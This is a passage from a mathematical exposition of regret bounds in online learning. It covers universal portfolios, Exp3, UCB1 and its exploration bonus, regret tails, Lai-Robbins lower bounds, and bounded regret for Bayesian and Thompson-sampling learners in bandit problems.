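The constant bound limits the Bayesian's regret only against its listed models. Suppose the Bayesian gives the two models above equal weights, and heads and tails alternate for 1,000 tosses. The Bayesian ends with the same total log loss as each model, as the bound allows. However, this loss is 511 nats higher than that of someone who forecast 0.5 throughout, and the gap keeps growing in proportion to T.

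A forecast of 0.5 is the equal average of the two models, but the Bayesian doesn't stay there because every toss shifts its weights towards one model or the other. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, observe that a Bayesian has no reason to match such averages, since they lie outside its class of models. Their algorithm slows the Bayesian update so that no single round moves the weights very far. With N models, its regret over T rounds against the best fixed average is at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N, which is 75 nats in this example.

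### Competing with every fixed portfolio

An investor can instead put every fixed division of wealth on the list. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that in a general market, a fixed division means a constant rebalanced portfolio, which the investor returns to the same proportions after every round. This is a demanding benchmark. Suppose that cash keeps its value while a stock alternately doubles and halves. Neither gains anything over two rounds. But an investor who rebalances to half cash and half stock multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and then by 0.75, a gain of 12.5%. After 100 rounds, they have about 361 times their starting wealth.

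In 1991 Thomas Cover proposed dividing the starting wealth evenly among all constant rebalanced portfolios and letting each share grow separately. With S assets, the portfolios vary along d = S − 1 dimensions. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) gives the regret of this "universal portfolio" as at most

d ln(T + 1)

on any sequence of price changes. In the example, the investor is guaranteed at least 361/101, or about 3.6 times its starting wealth, without knowing anything about the stock.

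Avrim Blum and Adam Kalai later found a short proof of nearly the same bound. A portfolio that invests a fraction T/(T + 1) of its wealth as the best portfolio in hindsight does, and the rest in any way, keeps at least 1/e of the best portfolio's wealth over T rounds. Such portfolios make up a fraction 1/(T + 1)ᵈ of all portfolios, so the universal portfolio trails the best one by at most d ln(T + 1) + 1 in log wealth. The learning rate stays at 1 because of curvature, and the logarithm comes only from the shrinking share of portfolios that are close enough to the best.

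In the betting market, where only one asset pays in each round, dividing wealth evenly among all portfolios is Bayesian learning with a uniform prior. Easley and colleagues conclude that this Bayesian learner's hindsight regret is also at most about d ln T in the worst case, even if no steady process generates the outcomes. They contrast this with the (d/2) ln T that Clarke and Barron found when a true distribution generates the outcomes.

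The factor of two comes partly from the choice of prior. Orabona shows that the Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to ½ lowers the worst-case bound to (d/2) ln T plus a constant. This prior puts more weight on portfolios that hold almost nothing of some assets. For a coin, the difference after 1,000 tosses is as follows.

| Prior over the coin's probability | Hindsight regret with 500 heads, in nats | Hindsight regret with 1,000 heads, in nats |
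|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Dirichlet (½, ½) | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The uniform prior's regret reaches the full ln T only when the best bet is at the edge of the range. The Dirichlet prior avoids this by allowing slightly more regret when the best bet is in the middle. No algorithm can have a worst-case regret much below (d/2) ln T, so the Dirichlet prior is optimal up to a constant. Orabona also proves that, for these bounds, the hardest markets are those where only one asset pays in each round.

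The universal portfolio takes a lot of computation because it averages over a continuum of portfolios. *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (2018) cites a running time per round proportional to T¹⁴S⁴ for one implementation. Simple gradient methods are much faster, but they treat each loss as linear and have regret of order √T. Second-order methods such as the Online Newton Step also use the curvature of past losses. They take smaller steps in directions where the losses have already given a lot of information, and recover regret of order log T. The Online Newton Step needs limits on how far prices can move in one round, and its regret bound gets worse as those limits widen. The algorithm in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* needs no such limits, and its regret is of order S ln(T + S).

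### Bandit feedback against an adversary

Exponential weights needs the loss of every action, but a bandit learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. UCB works with bandit feedback, but its guarantee assumes that each action's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. UCB chooses actions by applying a fixed rule to past payoffs, so the adversary in Orabona's argument can predict every choice and force a regret of T/2 over T rounds. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) also says that UCB's regret grows linearly in the adversarial case, and presents Exp3 as the alternative.

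Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", runs exponential weights on estimated losses. After playing an action, the learner records the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing that action, and it records zero for every other action. These estimates equal the true losses on average, even for actions the learner rarely tries. For example, if it plays an action with probability 0.1 and loses 0.5, it records a loss of 5, so its average estimate for that action is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

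The estimates are noisy, which raises the regret bound by a factor of √K. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the bound as √(2TK ln K). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 679, compared with 215 under full information. *The best of both worlds* (2012) reports that every bandit algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(KT), so some increase of this kind is unavoidable.

That paper also gives an algorithm for learners who do not know whether payoffs are random or set by an adversary. It starts with a method for random payoffs, keeps testing whether the data fit that assumption, and switches to a version of Exp3 if they do not. Orabona proves that a later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, handles both cases without switching. Its regret is at most of order √(KT) against an adversary, and at most of order log T when payoffs are random and one action is best.

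## How UCB works and where its logarithm comes from

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, the best-known version of UCB, for random payoffs between 0 and 1. UCB1 first plays each arm once. In every later round it gives each arm the index

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. It then plays the arm with the highest index. The second term is the exploration bonus. It shrinks when the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly while the learner pulls other arms.

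### A few rounds by hand

In the coin game, the two arms can be betting on heads and betting on tails. UCB1 records only the payoff of the bet it made, even though a losing bet on heads means tails would have won. Suppose the coin lands tails three times and then heads three times.

| Round | Index of heads | Index of tails | Bet | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Heads | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | Tails | 1 |
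| 3 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | Tails | 1 |
| 4 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 | Tails | 0 |
| 5 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | Heads | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 + 1.27 = 1.77 | 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70 | Heads | 1 |

In round 5, UCB1 bets on heads, although its only bet on heads lost and two of its three bets on tails won, because the bonus for heads has risen from 1.18 to 1.67 without any new bet on heads. With the same feedback, follow-the-leader would never have gone back to heads, because the average for heads was zero and the average for tails would have stayed above zero.

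### How many pulls the bonus allows

The regret bound for UCB1 comes from counting how often the algorithm can pull an inferior arm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the probability that the average of n payoffs lies more than ε above its true mean to exp(−2nε²). The same limit applies to errors of that size below the mean. When ε equals the bonus, the limit is exp(−4 ln t), or 1/t⁴.

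Suppose UCB1 pulls an arm with gap Δ. Then at least one of three things must be true:

- The best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus.
- The inferior arm's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus.
- Twice the inferior arm's bonus is more than Δ.

If the first two are false, the best arm's index is above its true mean, and the inferior arm's index is less than two bonuses above its true mean. UCB can then choose the inferior arm only if twice that arm's bonus exceeds the gap Δ. After 8 ln T/Δ² pulls of the inferior arm, its bonus is at most Δ/2, so this can no longer happen within T rounds.

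Further pulls require one of the two sampling errors. The proof allows for every combination of pull counts the two arms might have in round t, at most t² of them, so the probability of an error in that round is at most 2t²/t⁴ = 2/t². The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is π²/3, or about 3.3. Hence

expected pulls of the arm ≤ 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Multiplying by the gap and adding up the inferior arms gives the theorem of Auer and colleagues:

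regret ≤ Σ 8 ln T/Δ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ.

In the coin game, where Δ is 0.2, the bound is 369 after 10,000 rounds and 553 after a million. It is uninformative for about the first 1,460 rounds, because even a learner who always bet on tails would have regret below it.

In the long run, the bound is about four times too high. Once the learner has pulled the best arm many times, that arm's index is close to its true mean. The inferior arm then wins whenever its bonus exceeds Δ. Each pull lowers the bonus and the passing rounds raise it again, so the number of pulls stays near the value at which √(2 ln t/n) = Δ, which is

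n = 2 ln t/Δ².

This makes regret about 2 ln T/Δ for each inferior arm. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that regret approaches this rate in almost every run of a version of UCB with nearly the same bonus.

A later version, kl-UCB, replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper bound based on relative entropy. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) reports that kl-UCB achieves the lowest possible coefficient of ln T for common families of payoffs, including wins and losses. The table applies these formulas to the coin game.

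| Coin game, Δ = 0.2 | Regret at T = 10,000 | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for UCB1 | 369 | 553 |
| Long-run formula for UCB1 | 92 | 138 |
| Long-run formula for kl-UCB | 23 | 34 |
| Bayesian who sees every outcome | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The long-run formulas somewhat overstate regret at 10,000 rounds, when the best arm still has a noticeable bonus. If every average equalled its true mean, UCB1 would have a regret of about 62 at that point.

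### Why the regret never stops growing

UCB1's regret itself, not only the bound on it, grows without limit. Suppose UCB1 stopped pulling some arm for good. That arm's n would stay fixed while ln t kept rising, so its index would eventually pass 2. UCB1 would have to keep pulling at least one other arm, whose bonus would shrink towards zero. Since payoffs never exceed 1, that other arm's index would fall below 2, and UCB1 would pull the first arm again. UCB1 therefore pulls every arm infinitely often, and each pull of an inferior arm adds Δ to regret.

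These pulls become rare. Suppose bets on tails have an average payoff of 0.4, and the index of heads is 0.6. After 500 bets on tails, UCB1 makes the next one at about round 22,000. After 600, it makes the next one at about round 163,000, and after 700, at about round 1.2 million. The number of rounds grows by about 2% between one bet on tails and the next.

A learner who knows T in advance can use a bonus that does not grow during the run. Chen and colleagues analyse one such bonus, √(2 ln(T²/δ)/n), where δ is a small probability chosen by the user. An arm's index then stays fixed until the learner pulls that arm again. The logarithm remains because a larger T requires a larger bonus from the start.

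### What the growing bonus insures against

With a bonus of √(2/n), which does not depend on time, a learner could abandon the best arm forever. If its first 13 bets on heads all lost, heads would have an index of 0.39, below the true average of 0.4 for tails. The learner might then never bet on heads again. The chance of 13 such losses is only about seven in a million, but it does not shrink with T. Because the mistake adds 0.2 to expected regret in every later round, overall expected regret grows linearly.

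To prevent this, the chance of a lasting mistake must fall as the number of rounds it could affect grows. A mistake that lasts for T rounds adds ΔT to the regret, so its probability should be about 1/T. Setting Hoeffding's exp(−2nε²) equal to 1/T gives ε = √(ln T / (2n)). The logarithm in the bonus therefore comes from making the error probability inversely proportional to the regret at stake.

This rough calculation also gives the right minimum size for the bonus. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a bonus of √(ρ ln t/n), *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) reports a critical value of ρ = ½, below which logarithmic regret is no longer guaranteed. UCB1 uses ρ = 2, four times the critical value.

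Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, prove a precise version for two arms with normally distributed payoffs of variance σ². They write the bonus as √(2θ ln t/n), so that θ measures the amount of exploration. If θ is below σ², regret grows roughly like

T^(1 − θ/σ²).

If the bonus parameter θ is at least σ², regret is approximately 2θ ln T/Δ. Doubling θ from σ² therefore doubles regret in the long run, but halving it to σ²/2 makes regret grow roughly as √T instead of log T.

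A single unlucky payoff is enough to explain the exponent. Suppose the first payoff from the best arm is more than √(2θ ln T) below the other arm's mean. After one pull, the best arm's bonus is too small to close this gap before round T, so the learner is likely to stay with the other arm throughout. For a normal distribution, such a low payoff has a probability of roughly exp(−2θ ln T/(2σ²)), or T^(−θ/σ²). Staying with the worse arm loses about ΔT, so the expected regret from this event is of order T^(1 − θ/σ²). When θ is at least σ², this contribution no longer grows as a power of T, and most of the regret comes from routine exploration.

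In simulations by Guo and colleagues with a gap of 1, a standard deviation of 3 and 5,000 rounds, regret increased much more steeply as θ fell below its best value than as it rose above it. This asymmetry matters when designers tune a bandit algorithm on a simulator fitted to limited data. When the simulator was fitted to only 25 earlier observations, the θ that did best in it was often too low for enough exploration, and these cases accounted for 61% of the regret. Averaging over many plausible simulators led to higher choices of θ and cut the variance of UCB's regret from 1,137 to 573.

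The value of θ with the lowest long-run regret is exactly σ², which is at the edge of the safe range and leaves no margin for error. Fan and Glynn show that if the true variance is twice the assumed one, regret grows roughly like √T. Even with the right variance, a correlation of one third between successive payoffs from the same arm makes regret grow at least about as fast as √T.

Smaller bonuses can still do well in practice. Auer and colleagues tested UCB1-Tuned, a variant that adjusts the bonus to an estimate of each arm's variance. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of their experiments, which covered seven problems with two or ten arms and up to 100,000 rounds. They could not prove a regret bound for it. Its factor ρ is at most ¼, half the critical value, so the runs may have been too short or too few to reveal the rare failures.

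### How bad a bad run can be

Regret in a single run can be far higher than the expected regret. For normal payoffs with variance 1, Fan and Glynn report that the typical variation in UCB's regret follows a normal distribution. With two arms and a gap of 1, regret after a million rounds averages about 28, with a standard deviation of about 10.5.

Far above this range, the normal approximation fails. Fan and Glynn prove that when θ equals σ², the chance of losing more than x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a loss ten times as large is about a tenth as likely. The same holds for any algorithm with the lowest possible expected regret for normal payoffs.

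A tail heavier than 1/x would be incompatible with logarithmic expected regret. Expected regret is the area under the curve for the chance of losing more than x. With a tail of 1/x, each tenfold range of losses, such as 100 to 1,000, adds the same amount to this area. The maximum loss is of order T, so the total is of order log T.

Large losses almost always start with unlucky payoffs from the best arm. Only about log T bad pulls can make a learner abandon that arm for most of T rounds, because the learner then stops collecting the evidence that would correct the error. An inferior arm could look best for that long only if its payoffs were unusually high over a number of pulls proportional to T, which is exponentially unlikely.

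More exploration makes large regret less likely. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying θ by 1 + b multiplies expected regret by the same factor, and the probability that regret exceeds x then falls like x^−(1+b). Doubling θ doubles expected regret, but makes regret above 10x about a hundred times less likely than regret above x.

The tail is also thinner when payoffs can only be wins or losses. Applying Fan and Glynn's formula to kl-UCB with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a tail of about x^−1.8. For rates of 0.51 and 0.49 it is x^−1.06, almost as heavy as for normal payoffs. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much wider classes of payoffs. When payoffs have finitely many possible values, its upper bound on the tail exactly matches the lower bound.

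UCB1 has a wide margin of safety by this standard. Payoffs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, and UCB1 uses θ = 1, so Fan and Glynn's results imply a tail of x^−4 or thinner. Even so, moderately large losses become rare only slowly as T grows. Salomon and Audibert report that the chance of losing more than a suitable multiple of ln T/Δ is at most of order 1/(ln T)³, a bound that shrinks only eightfold between a thousand rounds and a million.

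They prove that an algorithm that doesn't know T in advance cannot make the chance of such a loss fall faster than a power of ln T for all payoffs between 0 and 1. A learner designed to work for any T cannot explore much early in a run, and being misled for a number of rounds proportional to ln T is enough to produce a loss of this size. A learner that knows T can use ln T in place of ln t from the first round. The chance of such a loss then falls like a power of T, though the algorithm may do poorly if the run stops early.

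### Whole models as arms

UCB can also use a list of models like the Bayesian's. Easley and colleagues describe an investor who treats each model θₖ as an arm. In each round, the investor picks one model and divides its wealth according to that model's probabilities, with the same logarithmic payoffs as the Bayesian. If the true distribution q is on the list, the gap of any other model is its relative entropy, and the UCB guarantee becomes

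regret ≤ (a term of order log T) × Σₖ 1/D(q‖θₖ),

where the sum runs over the wrong models.

In the earlier example with q = (0.7, 0.3), the gaps are therefore 0.028 nats for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.022 for (0.6, 0.4). These are small compared with the range of payoffs, which runs from ln 0.2 to ln 0.8, a width of 1.39. UCB1 is designed for a width of 1, so its bonus has to be 1.39 times as large. The sum of the inverse gaps is about 82, and with the constants of Auer and colleagues the bound is roughly 1,260 ln T nats. The bound falls below the loss from always using the worst model only after about 600,000 rounds.

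UCB1 probably performs better than its bound guarantees, but still poorly. If each model's average payoff equalled its expected value, UCB1 would use the true model in only about 45% of the first 10,000 rounds and would trail an investor who knew q by about 136 nats. The Bayesian with equal weights on these models trails by at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. As the wrong models get closer to the truth, their relative entropies shrink and UCB1's bound rises in inverse proportion, while the Bayesian's limit stays the same.

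Most of UCB's loss here comes from ignoring available evidence. If the first outcome occurs while the investor is using (0.8, 0.2), the investor earns ln 0.8 and can calculate that (0.7, 0.3) would have earned ln 0.7 and (0.6, 0.4) would have earned ln 0.6. UCB updates only the average payoff of the model it used, whereas the Bayesian uses the outcome to update all three models.

If the investor kept a full record of what every model would have earned, follow-the-leader would have bounded regret here too. After t rounds, the chance that a wrong model θ would have earned at least as much as the true one is at most (Σₛ√(qₛθₛ))ᵗ, which is 0.9933ᵗ for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.9945ᵗ for (0.6, 0.4). Summing these bounds over all rounds gives at most about 149 rounds with the first wrong model and 181 with the second. Multiplying by the gaps gives a total regret of at most 8.1 nats, however long the investor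 continues.

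## Why bandit feedback can force logarithmic regret on a Bayesian too

An investor who runs UCB on a list of models ignores available evidence. In many bandit problems no such evidence exists, and in some of them no learner can avoid the logarithmic regret that UCB incurs, not even a perfect Bayesian with only two models.

### The Lai-Robbins bound

The classic result comes from Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. They consider arms whose payoffs all come from one known family of distributions, such as coins with unknown success rates. Their bound applies to any learner with low regret on every problem in the family. "Low" means that regret eventually falls below every positive power of T, however small. For such a learner and large T, each inferior arm satisfies

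expected pulls of the arm ≥ about ln T / D(arm‖best arm),

where D is the relative entropy between the payoff distributions of the two arms.

If two separate coins win with probability 0.6 and 0.4, the relative entropy is 0.081, so the learner must flip the worse coin about 12.3 ln T times in T rounds. Each of those flips loses 0.2 on average, so regret is about 2.5 ln T, or 34 after a million rounds. The long-run formula for kl-UCB gives the same number.

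The condition that regret be low on every problem is necessary, because a learner that always pulls the first arm has zero regret whenever that arm is best, but linear regret otherwise.

Lai and Robbins also assume that for any possible average payoff, the family contains another that is higher by as little as we like. A finite list of models does not meet this condition, so their theorem does not cover the perfect Bayesian, but their method of proof still applies.

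### The change-of-measure argument

An arm that is inferior in one problem can be the best arm in an altered problem that is otherwise the same. A learner with low regret on both must pull that arm rarely in the original problem and almost always in the altered one. As with UCB, the chance of wrongly abandoning the arm in the altered problem must be only about 1/T.

The other arms have the same payoff distributions in both problems, so only pulls of the chosen arm can distinguish them. In the original problem, each pull adds an average of D nats to the log odds against the altered problem, where D is the relative entropy between the arm's two payoff distributions. Suppose the learner stops pulling the arm after collecting x nats of evidence. The same payoffs are less likely in the altered problem by a factor of eˣ. Statisticians call this recalculation of probabilities under a different distribution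 a change of measure. To reduce the chance of wrongly abandoning the arm in the altered problem to 1/T, the learner needs x to be about ln T, which takes about (ln T)/D pulls.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, turn the argument into a short proof. Let N be the number of pulls of the chosen arm in T rounds. The relative entropy between everything the learner sees in the original problem and everything it sees in the altered one is exactly

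E[N] × D,

where the expectation is for the original problem. The learner's own choices add nothing to this, because it follows the same rule in both problems.

Now let x be the expected share of rounds that the learner gives to the arm in the original problem, and y the share in the altered one. A large difference between x and y requires enough evidence to tell the problems apart. Garivier and colleagues show that

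E[N] × D ≥ (1 − x) ln(1/(1 − y)) − ln 2.

In the altered problem, 1 − y is the share of rounds spent on inferior arms. Low regret makes this share nearly as small as 1/T, so the logarithm on the right is close to ln T. Since x goes to zero in the original problem, dividing by D gives the bound of (ln T)/D pulls.

This holds for every altered problem, and the one hardest to distinguish from the original gives the strongest bound. In a rich family, the arm in that problem is only slightly better than the original best arm, so D approaches the relative entropy in the Lai-Robbins formula.

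The formula describes regret in the very long run and can be far too high over shorter periods. In a simulation by Garivier and colleagues with six arms and success rates between 0.005 and 0.05, the regret of Thompson sampling, a Bayesian algorithm, grew almost linearly at first and then stayed below the formula's lower bound. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) used movie ratings to test algorithms that have the best possible long-run regret, and their regret also stayed below the bound at every horizon.

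*Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) gives a version that holds for any T. It subtracts from ln T the logarithm of the learner's combined regret in the two problems and a term that depends on the gaps. Suppose the combined regret for the 0.6 and 0.4 coins is 200 after a million rounds. With the best choice of altered problem, this version guarantees only about 33 pulls of the worse coin and a regret of 6.7, while the long-run formula gives a regret of 34.

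### Two models are enough

A richer class of models makes the Lai-Robbins bound larger, but regret can grow even when there are only two models. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) prove this in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* with a two-armed example. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm's payoff is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is +Δ in the good model and −Δ in the bad model. The learner knows all of this except which model is true.

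Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, describe a similar decision, in which a company chooses each week whether to buy a new form of advertising. The company knows how it performs without the advertising, but can only find out whether the advertising pays by buying it.

Theorem 6 of Bubeck and colleagues states that for any learner and any T, regret under at least one of the two models is at least

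ln(TΔ²/2) / (4Δ).

To derive it, let n be the expected number of pulls of the risky arm over T rounds if the bad model is true. Each of these pulls loses Δ, so

regret under the bad model = Δn.

Under the good model, the learner loses Δ whenever it plays the safe arm. Its choice in each round therefore acts as a statistical test between the models, with an error if it plays the risky arm under the bad model or the safe arm under the good one. By a standard inequality, the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least ½ exp(−D), where D is the relative entropy between the distributions of the data under the two models.

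The relative entropy between normal distributions with means −Δ and +Δ and a standard deviation of 1 is (2Δ)²/2, or 2Δ². Pulls of the safe arm add nothing, since it pays 0 under both models. The relative entropy of the data is therefore never more than 2Δ²n, and the two error probabilities add up to at least ½ exp(−2Δ²n) in every round. Multiplying by the loss Δ and adding up T rounds gives

regret under the bad model + regret under the good model ≥ (ΔT/2) exp(−2Δ²n).

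The larger of the two regrets is at least Δn. It is also at least half their sum, and therefore at least the average of these two limits:

larger regret ≥ ½ [Δn + (ΔT/4) exp(−2Δ²n)].

Pulling the risky arm more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n = ln(TΔ²/2)/(2Δ²). At this n, the right side equals ln(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ) + 1/(4Δ), and dropping the last term gives the theorem.

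With Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the bound is about 12.4. Each tenfold increase in T adds another 2.9.

A learner can keep its regret bounded under the bad model, but only by accepting high regret under the good one. Suppose that, with Δ = 0.2, it limits its regret under the bad model to 10, which allows 50 pulls of a bad arm. The inequality for the sum then implies that its regret under the good model is at least 1,800 after a million rounds and 18,000 after ten million. Lattimore and Munos prove the same kind of trade-off for any two models of a two-armed bandit with normal payoffs, if the best arm differs between the models and one arm has the same mean in both.

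### The consequence for a Bayesian

The theorem covers every learner that chooses on the basis of past payoffs, so it also covers a Bayesian. Suppose the prior gives each model a probability of ½. Bayes regret is then the average of the two regrets, which is at least half of the larger one:

Bayes regret ≥ ln(TΔ²/2) / (8Δ).

For Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, this is about 6.2. The Bayesian considers only two models, one of which is true, and updates exactly, yet its Bayes regret grows without limit.

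If the best possible Bayesian knows T, its strategy is roughly to pull the risky arm until the odds against the good model reach some level B to one, and then switch permanently to the safe arm. It has no reason to switch back, because the safe arm gives it no more evidence.

If the bad model is true, the log odds against the good model rise by 2Δ² per pull on average. Reaching the limit takes about ln B/(2Δ²) pulls and loses ln B/(2Δ). If the good model is true, the evidence misleads the Bayesian this badly with a probability of about 1/B, and it then loses about ΔT. The average of the two losses is smallest at B = 2Δ²T, which gives

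Bayes regret ≈ [ln(2Δ²T) + 1] / (4Δ).

With Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the Bayesian abandons the arm once the odds that it is bad reach about 80,000 to one. It pulls a bad arm about 141 times before stopping, for a regret of 28. With a good arm, its expected regret is only 2.5 and does not increase with T. Regret grows with T only when the arm is bad, because abandoning a good arm by mistake loses more reward when more rounds remain, so the Bayesian demands stronger evidence before it stops.

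Under full-information feedback, the Bayesian would see the risky arm's payoff in every round, even while playing the safe arm. It could then choose the risky arm whenever the total of that arm's past payoffs was positive. With Δ = 0.2, this rule has a regret of about 2.6 under either model, however long it runs.

| Δ = 0.2, prior ½ on each model | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
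| Lower bound on the larger regret, bandit feedback | 6.6 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| Lower bound on Bayes regret, bandit feedback | 3.3 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Approximate Bayes regret of the best Bayesian, bandit feedback | 9.6 | 15.4 | 21.1 |
| Bayes regret, full information | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Knowing that only two models are possible reduces the coefficient of ln T by a factor of four, but regret still grows logarithmically. If the risky arm could have any mean, the Lai-Robbins formula would give a regret of about 2 ln T/Δ when the true mean is −Δ, or 138 after a million rounds. With only two models, the same argument gives ln T/(2Δ), or about 35.

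Exact updating is also not enough to keep regret logarithmic. Under full information, a Bayesian can always take the action with the highest expected payoff under its current beliefs. If it did the same here, starting with a pull of the risky arm, it would permanently abandon that arm as soon as the bad model became more likely. With Δ = 0.2, it would abandon a good arm about 75% of the time, and its expected regret under the good model would be about 150,000 after a million rounds. To avoid this, a Bayesian has to consider how pulling the risky arm would inform its later choices.

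### Which guarantee survives

Bandit feedback breaks only one of the two steps in the proof of constant regret under full information. The mixture argument still holds for the payoffs the Bayesian observes. In the two-model example, no matter how the Bayesian plays, the total expected relative entropy between the true distribution of those payoffs and its forecasts is at most ln 2.

The other step, from good forecasts to good choices, compared the chosen action with the best one, which requires good forecasts for both. While the Bayesian plays the safe arm, it correctly forecasts a payoff of 0 in every round, even if it is wrong about the risky arm. It can therefore choose the wrong arm every time despite perfectly forecasting the payoffs it sees.

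A perfect Bayesian's regret is thus bounded under full-information feedback, given a fixed gap. It is also bounded in bandit problems where each payoff reveals what the other actions would have earned, as in the original coin game. In other bandit problems, a finite prior that contains the truth guarantees bounded regret only if the list of models meets a further condition.

Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989), in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled i.i.d. processes*, proved a lower bound on regret for learners who know the set of possible models. Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Bounded Regret for Finitely Parameterized Multi-Armed Bandits*, restate it for finite lists of models using what they call the confusion set. A model belongs to this set if it has a different best arm from the true model but gives the true best arm the same average payoff.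 If an arm's average payoff determines its whole payoff distribution, as it does when payoffs are wins and losses, pulling the true best arm never provides evidence against a model in the confusion set.

If the confusion set is not empty, every learner with low regret on all the listed models has at least logarithmic regret under the true model. The coefficient of ln T depends on the mix of inferior arms that can rule out the confusing models with the least regret. If the set is empty, bounded regret is possible.

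In the two-model example, the good model is in the bad model's confusion set because the safe arm gives a reward of 0 in both. The bad model is not in the good model's confusion set, because if the good model is true, the risky arm is best and each pull of it provides more evidence against the bad model. This is why the best Bayesian's regret grows under the bad model but stays at about 2.5 under the good one.

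If no model on the list has a confusing alternative, we can extend the guarantee to a Bayesian. Suppose some algorithm keeps its regret below a constant C under every listed model. A Bayesian that plans ahead to minimise its Bayes regret does at least as well as this algorithm on average over the prior, so its Bayes regret is at most C. Its regret under the true model is therefore at most C/λ for any number of rounds, where λ is the true model's prior weight.

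## What prior knowledge restores constant regret under bandit feedback

A bandit learner can have constant regret if the payoffs of the best arm are enough to show that it is the best. In the simplest case, the learner knows the payoff distributions of two arms but not which arm has which distribution. Lai and Robbins found in *Optimal sequential sampling from two populations* (1984), a year before their logarithmic lower bound, that a rule based on likelihood ratios has bounded regret in this case.

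### Two known arms in an unknown order

Suppose a learner knows that one of two coins, A and B, wins with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and it starts with even odds on which is better. A win with A or a loss with B multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5. Whichever coin it flips, the learner gets evidence for the truth with probability 0.6 and equally strong evidence against it with probability 0.4.

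This is the original coin game in another form. A Bayesian that always flips the coin more likely to be better has a total regret of 2.5, as before, even though it sees only its own payoffs. If it did not know the two success rates, its regret would grow like 2.5 ln T, by the Lai-Robbins bound.

Bubeck and colleagues give a rule that needs only the two average payoffs, not the full distributions:

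- Play each arm once.
- If the higher of the two observed averages is above the midpoint between the known means, play that arm.
- Otherwise, play both arms once and check again.

UCB compares the arms with each other, so it must keep returning to an arm it has neglected. Under the midpoint rule, the learner instead compares each arm's average with the midpoint, which is fixed. If unlucky rewards lead the learner to leave the best arm, the other arm's average eventually falls below the midpoint and the learner switches back.

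The proof that regret stays bounded is short. Let the best arm have mean 0 and the other −Δ, so the midpoint is −Δ/2, and suppose payoffs vary no more than a normal distribution with variance 1. The chance that an average of n payoffs is off by Δ/2 in a given direction is then at most exp(−nΔ²/8). After its opening pull, the rule plays the inferior arm in only two situations:

- The inferior arm's average is above −Δ/2. Each such pull adds to that arm's count n, so the expected number of these pulls is at most the sum of exp(−nΔ²/8) over all n, which is less than 8/Δ².
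- Both averages are at or below −Δ/2. The rule then plays the best arm too, so this can happen only once for each count n of the best arm. The same sum limits the expected number to 8/Δ².

Adding the opening pull and multiplying by the gap gives

regret ≤ Δ + 16/Δ

for any number of rounds. With Δ = 0.2, this is 80.2. Wins and losses vary less than the proof allows for, and using Hoeffding's inequality instead gives Δ + 4/Δ, or 20.2 for the two coins.

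Bubeck and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better. Suppose payoffs are normal with variance 1 and the learner could see both arms' payoffs after every round. Each round would provide Δ² nats of evidence about the order of the arms. By the inequality for statistical tests used in the example with a safe and a risky arm, the chances of a wrong choice in round t under the two possible orders add up to at least ½ exp(−(t − 1)Δ²). Multiplying by Δ and adding up the rounds shows that, for large T, regret under at least one order is at least

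1/(4Δ).

With Δ = 0.2, the bound is 1.25 and applies from about round 100. Since it holds even for a learner with full information, bandit feedback can raise the lowest possible regret by no more than a constant factor here.

### Thompson sampling with the matching prior

Bubeck and Liu, in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, apply Thompson sampling, a Bayesian algorithm, to the same problem. The prior gives each of the two possible orders of the arms a probability of ½. The algorithm draws an order from the posterior and plays the arm that is best under it, so it plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is best.

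With normal payoffs of variance 1, the log odds in favour of the true order after t rounds are

tΔ²/2 + sampling error.

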